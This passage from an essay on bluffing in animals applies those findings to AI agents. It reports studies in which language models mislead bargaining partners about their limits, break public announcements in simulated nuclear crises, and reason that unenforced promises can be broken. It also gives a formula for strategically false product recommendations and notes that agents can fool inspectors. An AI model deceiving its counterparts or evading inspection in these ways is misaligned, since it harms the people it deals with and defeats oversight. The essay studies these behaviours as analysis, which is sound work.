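| **Mantis shrimp, newly molted** | Ability to strike | 15 of 17 soft residents in one experiment; unknown in the wild | Intruder: a dangerous blow if the resident is hard. Bluffer: its cavity, and perhaps its life if it flees too late | The shell hardens within ten days; soft residents flee larger intruders |
| **Fiddler crabs with regrown claws** | Grip | 7% to 45% of males | Rival: little while pushing, more once claws lock. Bluffer: often his burrow | Rivals that persist; how often males lose claws; perhaps crowding |
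| **Slender crayfish** | Pinch strength | Unknown; males with equal claws can differ tenfold | Both: possible loss of a claw, which can take two years to regrow | Opponents with equally large claws |
| **Snapping shrimp** | Body size | Unknown; males with oversized claws display more | Both: a long, escalated contest | Perhaps rivals that keep fighting |
| **Paper wasps with painted faces** | Fighting ability | Unknown in nature | Rival: a hard fight if the face is accurate. Bluffer: extra attacks and perhaps her rank | Rivals attack wasps that look strong but act weak |
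| **White-crowned sparrows with painted crowns** | Rank | Unknown in nature | Both: very little, usually a moment's feeding | Unclear; perhaps predators |
| **Hermit crabs** | Body size | Unknown; crabs with large claws for their size display longer | Both: possible injury, worst for a crab with an exposed abdomen | Exposed crabs tend not to threaten |
| **Song sparrows** | Readiness to attack | Unknown; some males consistently signal more than their aggressiveness suggests | Rival: an attack if the threat is genuine. Bluffer: an attack at close range | Soft song carries only a short way; perhaps retaliation |

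## What this predicts for populations of AI agents

A soft mantis shrimp can threaten a rival even though it can't fight, much as a buyer's bargaining program can threaten to walk away from a price it would accept. In both cases, the receiver has to decide whether to test the threat without seeing the sender's real position. Many such programs are now AI agents, which here means systems built on large language models that choose their own actions and exchange messages with people or each other.

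Biologists can study threats that evolved over thousands of generations. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, so the evidence has to come from simulations in which threats could evolve and from games between a few language models.

### Simulated animals with evolving threats

Noble's simulated animals never evolved reliable threats, even though they could watch each other prepare to attack or flee. A network of five artificial neurons controlled each animal, and attacking or fleeing took at least four time steps. In each generation, a population of 100 fought 500 contests, and the animals that gained the most per contest left the most offspring.

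The animals averaged less than zero units per contest. They would have averaged 50, half the value of the prize, if they had exchanged accurate signals of strength without losing any units by signaling. When strength varied continuously, about a quarter of contests ended only when one animal overpowered the other, and most of these were between animals that were not closely matched. The opponent's strength accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how aggressively an animal behaved after four steps. In a typical run, the weakest animals opened aggressively about a third of the time. These bluffs probably fooled few opponents, since weak animals won about as often in a comparison group whose members couldn't see each other.

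Three years earlier, Wheeler and de Bourcier (1995) reported experiments with simulated animals that competed for food, in *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor*. According to Noble, they concluded that honest signals of aggressiveness can be stable if they are costly enough to produce. A companion paper, de Bourcier and Wheeler's *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (1995), describes further, similar experiments. Thirty animals searched for food on a flat square. An animal's aggression rose whenever it moved toward another animal and fell when it didn't. Touching another animal counted as a fight and drained 100 units of energy per time step, a third of what each animal started with. Every animal signaled its aggression to all others in view, and its genes set how much the signal exaggerated that aggression, from 0% to 100%.

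When signaling took very little energy, the most extreme bluffers did best in every run. When it took 100 times as much, animals that exaggerated by less than 50% did best. Exaggeration was still an advantage, and when de Bourcier and Wheeler tried to eliminate it by making signaling take much more energy, the whole population died.

de Bourcier and Wheeler then let receivers evolve too. An animal could ignore signals, take them at face value or give them up to twice their stated weight, and signals could now understate aggression as well as exaggerate it. When signals took little energy, the population usually consisted of extreme bluffers that gave each other's bluffs the maximum weight. Their explanation is that the animals had no other information about their rivals, and that ignoring signals led to fights. When signals took a lot of energy, animals understated their aggression and receivers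 compensated by giving the signals more weight. A signal at half the true level, doubled by the receiver, has the same effect as an accurate one and takes half the energy.

The simulations disagree partly because they allowed different kinds of lie. In de Bourcier and Wheeler's simulation, a signal was always a fixed multiple of the animal's real aggression. An animal that doubled its signals still signaled more when it was more aggressive, so its signals remained informative, like the exaggerated crests in the model by Dashtbali and colleagues. In Noble's simulation, weak animals could make the same opening move as strong ones. They could also watch an opponent attack and then escape after a few blows, so judging the opponent's opening move correctly mattered less.

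The receivers differed too. De Bourcier and Wheeler gave theirs a built-in tendency to move away from threatening signals, which evolution could only strengthen or weaken, whereas Noble's had to evolve a response from nothing. Noble concluded that the earlier simulation was rather specific and that its result did not apply to the contests in the new one.

Language models can say anything, just as the weak animals in Noble's simulation could open in any way. But they have learned from human writing what a threat means, so they start out responding to threats, as the animals in de Bourcier and Wheeler's simulation did. If the early simulations are any guide, they could keep responding to threats despite a good deal of bluffing when they have no better information about each other.

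A game in *Co-operative and competitive signalling* helps show when honest signaling should last. One player knows something, such as whether there is food nearby, and the other responds to its signal. Honest signaling is stable only if both players benefit from the response on balance. Two rivals meet this condition only in part, since they disagree about who should get the prize but both lose by fighting over it. Bargaining AI agents are in a similar position, because they disagree about the price but both lose if a good deal falls through. The game leaves out the risk that a receiver will test a false signal and leave the sender worse off for sending it, which keeps threats honest in Enquist's model.

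### Robots that hid their food

Agents can also mislead rivals by hiding information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this in detailed simulations of real robots, in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Groups of ten robots searched an arena containing food and poison, and each could flash a blue light visible to the others. Only eight could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might lose its place.

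At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more blue light came from around the food, and other robots evolved to approach the light. Selection then favored robots that stayed dark while feeding. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations, but it did not reach zero within 500 generations.

Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment lost its advantage as it spread. The light became less informative, so other robots paid less attention to it, and a robot that flashed while feeding lost less. By the end, about 61% of robots never flashed near food, while 11% did so more than half the time. Large differences between individuals can therefore persist because selection is too weak to remove them. Some of the variation in bluffing among AI agents might have the same kind of cause, rather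 than reflecting a balance between strategies that work equally well.

### Claims about a walk-away point

Bargaining experiments make it easy to identify a bluff, because the researchers set each agent's real limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal could always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, the agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If they reached no deal, both got nothing.

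Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba each played both roles, with 80 trials per condition. Another language model, given the true limits, scored the conversations for honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. Agents given both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. By this scoring, they rarely told outright lies but often misled their opponents or withheld information. In one case, a seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

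The deception brought no clear benefit. The buyer still got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. Agents that didn't know their opponent's limit opened with a demand beyond it in about two-thirds of trials. Their better-informed opponents conceded more than in trials where both sides knew the limits. An agent can therefore appear determined because it doesn't know how unreasonable its demand is, much as a weak crayfish may act strong because it doesn't know it is weak.

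Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit. Training moved prices in the trained side's favor by 35% to 47% of the available gains and made that side less honest. A trained buyer's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the messages, so its misleading text seems to have helped. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers accepted deals that left them worse off than walking away.

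At least 97.5% of negotiations between the untrained models ended in a deal, so those agents hardly ever walked away. The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, and each untrained model bargained only with itself. The honesty scores depend somewhat on which model judges the trials, and a person checked only 20 of them. The results show that agents misstate their limits and that training for profit can make this worse, but the experiments didn't test a market where agents meet repeatedly and learn whom to believe.

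### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared threats with actions more directly. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do. Payne scored each action on a scale that went up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

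Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's pattern depended on how severe the action was:

| Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced (a bluff) | More severe than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 200** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| **200 to 500** | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| **Above 500** | 40% | 0% | 60% |

When Claude's actions in serious confrontations didn't match what it had announced, it usually did more than it had said it would. This is the opposite of bluffing, and resembles the behavior of the song sparrows that attack with little warning.

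The table doesn't show how often Claude's most serious threats were bluffs, because it seems to group turns by what Claude did rather than what it threatened. Suppose a player announces a major strike 20 times but carries out only ten, and strikes another 15 times after announcing something milder. Of its 25 strikes, 40% match the announcement, 60% exceed it and none are bluffs, exactly as in the bottom row. But half of its threats to strike were bluffs, and those ten turns would appear in such a table under milder actions. A rival needs to know what usually follows a threat, so the turns would have to be regrouped by announcement.

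GPT-5.2's games show how a reputation can mislead. It was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, sometimes by escalating suddenly against opponents that expected restraint. In one game it announced a serious escalation on the second-to-last turn but did something much milder. On the last turn it chose a major nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. Its earlier bluffs had made this real threat easier to dismiss, and its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

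Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and attacks. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate after other actions. The models also never chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. Bluffing gains an agent little if its opponents almost never give way.

These results may not generalize. Each pairing of different models played only six games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, which may have encouraged erratic play. Because both sides chose their announcements and actions at the same time, a threat could influence an opponent only on later turns.

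*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this last problem by letting the agents see each other's nonbinding messages before either acts. One of its games, Snowdrift, ranks the outcomes in the same order as the hawk-dove game. Researchers could use this game to measure bluffing by pairing an agent with a scripted opponent that always announces it will escalate. Like the stuffed bird in the sparrow experiments, this opponent would not back down or react to anything the agent did.

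### Planned lies and broken promises

An agent that announces one action and takes another may have changed its mind rather than bluffed. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tells these apart by asking each agent for a private plan, then a public announcement, then a final action. If an agent plans one action, announces another and carries out its plan, it intended to mislead from the start. If it announces its real plan and then does something else, it probably changed its mind. Biologists can't ask a sparrow for its plan. However, asking an agent both what it will do and what it will say may itself suggest that the two could differ.

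AI models sometimes state their reason for breaking their word. In a fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then reasoned that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". This reasoning resembles Maynard Smith's argument about threats that an animal can make without effort or risk.

Instructions and memory also affect how agents lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a resource-management game in which agents could attack each other. Permission to lie mainly led to more bluffing and more feints, in which an agent announced one target and attacked another. Agents that could remember each other's reputations lied just as often overall, but they less often promised peace and then attacked. Reputation may therefore limit the most damaging kind of lie without making agents more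 honest in general.

### Predictions for bargaining agents

The predictions below are inferences from the animal studies and models. None of the experiments above tested them in a large population of agents that threaten each other.

One prediction is that a population of bargaining agents will contain both bluffs and genuine threats. Bluffing benefits an agent while most threats are genuine, but not once receivers have good reason to test them. The models' mixture of kept and broken announcements fits this prediction, but it may only reflect their training and instructions. A better test would vary the share of agents that have a better offer elsewhere. If the others bluffed equally often regardless of that share, even after a long time to learn, that would be evidence against the prediction.

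Bluffing should also be more common where testing a threat is risky for the receiver and a failed bluff does the sender little harm. Suppose a seller's agent stands to make a profit of 50, and the buyer's agent says it will walk away unless the price drops by 10. Giving in leaves the seller with 40. Refusing earns it 10 more than that if the buyer is bluffing, but 40 less if the threat is genuine. By the threshold C/(V + C), with V = 10 and C = 40, the seller should refuse only if more than 80% of such threats are bluffs.

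The threshold changes with the seller's alternatives. If the seller could make a profit of 35 from another buyer, it earns only 5 less by losing this one than by giving in, and the threshold drops to 33%. If the seller can call back a buyer that really leaves and accept its terms, at a cost of 1, refusing is worthwhile once more than about 9% of threats are bluffs. Bluffs should therefore work best on sellers that have only one buyer and can't call it back.

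A buyer whose bluff fails can often still pay the original price. In that case bluffing loses it nothing, so every buyer without a better offer might as well threaten to leave. If 30% of buyers have a better offer, 70% of threats are bluffs, and the seller should still give in to all of them. If only 10% have one, 90% of threats are bluffs, and the seller should refuse.

Now suppose a buyer forfeits a deposit of 5 to the marketplace if it threatens to leave and then stays. With ten genuine buyers in every 100, the two sides are in balance when 40 of the other 90 bluff and sellers refuse two-thirds of threats. A bluffer then breaks even, gaining 10 a third of the time and losing 5 otherwise.

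As with the begging chicks, a larger deposit would mainly make receivers more trusting. If it rose to 20, fewer buyers would bluff at first. Once sellers learned to trust threats more, they would refuse only a third of them, and 40 of the 90 buyers would still bluff. A penalty reduces bluffing permanently only if enough sellers keep refusing threats anyway, for instance because they have other buyers waiting. With a deposit of 20, more than a third of sellers would have to keep refusing. An experiment that measured bluffing only right after the penalty increased could therefore overstate the benefit.

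Agents should also bluff by relying on a reputation they earned when they were stronger, as mantis shrimp may do after a molt. An agent with several suppliers might walk away from ten bad deals and then lose all its suppliers but one. Its next threat to leave is a bluff, but the remaining supplier has reason to believe it if it remembers the ten earlier refusals. Researchers could test this by secretly removing an agent's alternatives and counting how many of its bluffs must be exposed before its partners stop giving in.

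Finally, agents that people design or train for profit may bluff closer to the limit of what receivers will bear. A snapping shrimp's claw can't adjust itself to the odds, but a program can. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that plays a seller and knows whether its product is good. It always recommends a good product, and recommends a bad one with probability

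q = p(v − price) / [(1 − p)(price − u)],

where p is the chance that the product is good, and v and u are what a good and a bad one are worth to the buyer. If half of the products are good, a good one is worth 10, a bad one is worth nothing and the price is 6, the agent recommends two-thirds of the bad ones. Then 40% of its recommendations are false, and a buyer that follows them all breaks even exactly. These are false claims about quality and not threats, but a program could calculate how often to threaten in the same way.

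### Where the comparison with animals fails

An animal caught bluffing can be injured or killed. If one copy of an AI agent is caught, its operator may lose a single deal while a thousand other copies carry on, which makes bluffing safer. But copies tend to behave alike, so catching one may reveal how the others behave, whereas catching one newly molted mantis shrimp in a bluff reveals little about the next resident. Copying should therefore encourage bluffing where receivers can't tell which agents are copies, and discourage it where they can.

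The ability to change identity more clearly favors bluffing. Suppose a successful bluff gains an agent 10 and exposure ruins a reputation worth 50. Bluffing is then worthwhile on average only if fewer than one in six bluffs fail. If the agent can replace its identity and lose only 2, that threshold rises to five in six. Receivers might respond by distrusting all newcomers, including honest ones. Requiring deposits or lasting identities would restore some of the penalty, though an operator could still buy a trusted identity and use its reputation to bluff.

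Inspection should usually favor honesty. A seller might ask for proof of the rival offer, or a trusted third party might examine the buyer's instructions. Even occasional detection can matter. In an earlier example based on Gardner and Morris's model, bluffing stopped being worthwhile once intruders saw through 16% of bluffs. But an agent can show an inspector one set of instructions and act on another, and its written reasoning may not determine its behavior. Inspection can also harm an honest agent, because a seller that learns the highest price a buyer would pay can demand exactly that. For a similar reason, Maynard Smith thought an animal would not benefit from truthfully announcing how long it would persist.

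Fast learning could make bluffing more or less common. Within hours, bluffers can learn which receivers give in, and receivers can learn which threats are empty. If receivers learn faster, bluffing should decline sooner than it would in animals, but if senders learn faster, they can aim their bluffs at the agents least likely to test them. When both learn quickly, the population may cycle, as it can in Gardner and Morris's model, so a measurement may be out of date within a week. Language models don't always use what they could learn, though. Claude's opponents in the nuclear games had a record of its tendency to go further than it announced, but Payne reports that they failed to adapt.

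AI agents may also intend to deceive, which no argument about mantis shrimp or fiddler crabs requires. An agent that can plan a lie can save it for the occasions when it is most likely to work, so intention probably makes bluffing more effective. It also gives developers something to change, because they can train or instruct an agent not to mislead others even when it would profit. (Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that words such as "lying" are metaphors when applied to their agents. The definition of a bluff doesn't depend on settling that question.)

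Injury matters to an animal because injured animals leave fewer offspring, but a failed negotiation matters to an AI agent only as far as its training or instructions make it matter. Developers can also change what an agent treats as a loss. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores giving an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless for it to care about, so that others will threaten that instead of something important. In one scenario, an airline negotiating over landing fees may threaten to cancel flights or to burn its own money. If the agent negotiating with the airline minds the burned money as much as the canceled flights, it should give in to the two threats equally often. Bluffing might be just as common, but carrying out a threat would do less damage.

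### Would other agents keep bluffers in check?

Paper wasps attack rivals that look strong but act weak, probably because they benefit from it. AI agents might similarly test each other's threats, or refuse to deal with an agent they had caught bluffing.

Exposing a bluff in public might also encourage other agents to bluff. An agent that sees a bluff fail learns that bluffs can fail, but it may also learn that bluffing is possible and try it when the risk looks smaller. This can't happen among animals whose misleading signals are part of their bodies, since a crab can't copy another crab's claw.

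Refusing a false threat may do little to stop other agents from copying the bluff if the bluffer loses nothing when refused. Copying should be less likely if the bluffer loses a deal or a deposit. Receivers also have their own reason to resist, because a successful bluff takes something from them.

An experiment could compare agents that have watched a bluff succeed, agents that have watched a bluff fail and the bluffer suffer a real loss, and agents that have watched only honest bargaining. If agents that saw the failed bluff then bluffed more than those that saw only honest bargaining, public exposure would be spreading the behavior it was meant to discourage, and an agent that receives a threat might do better to test it in private.
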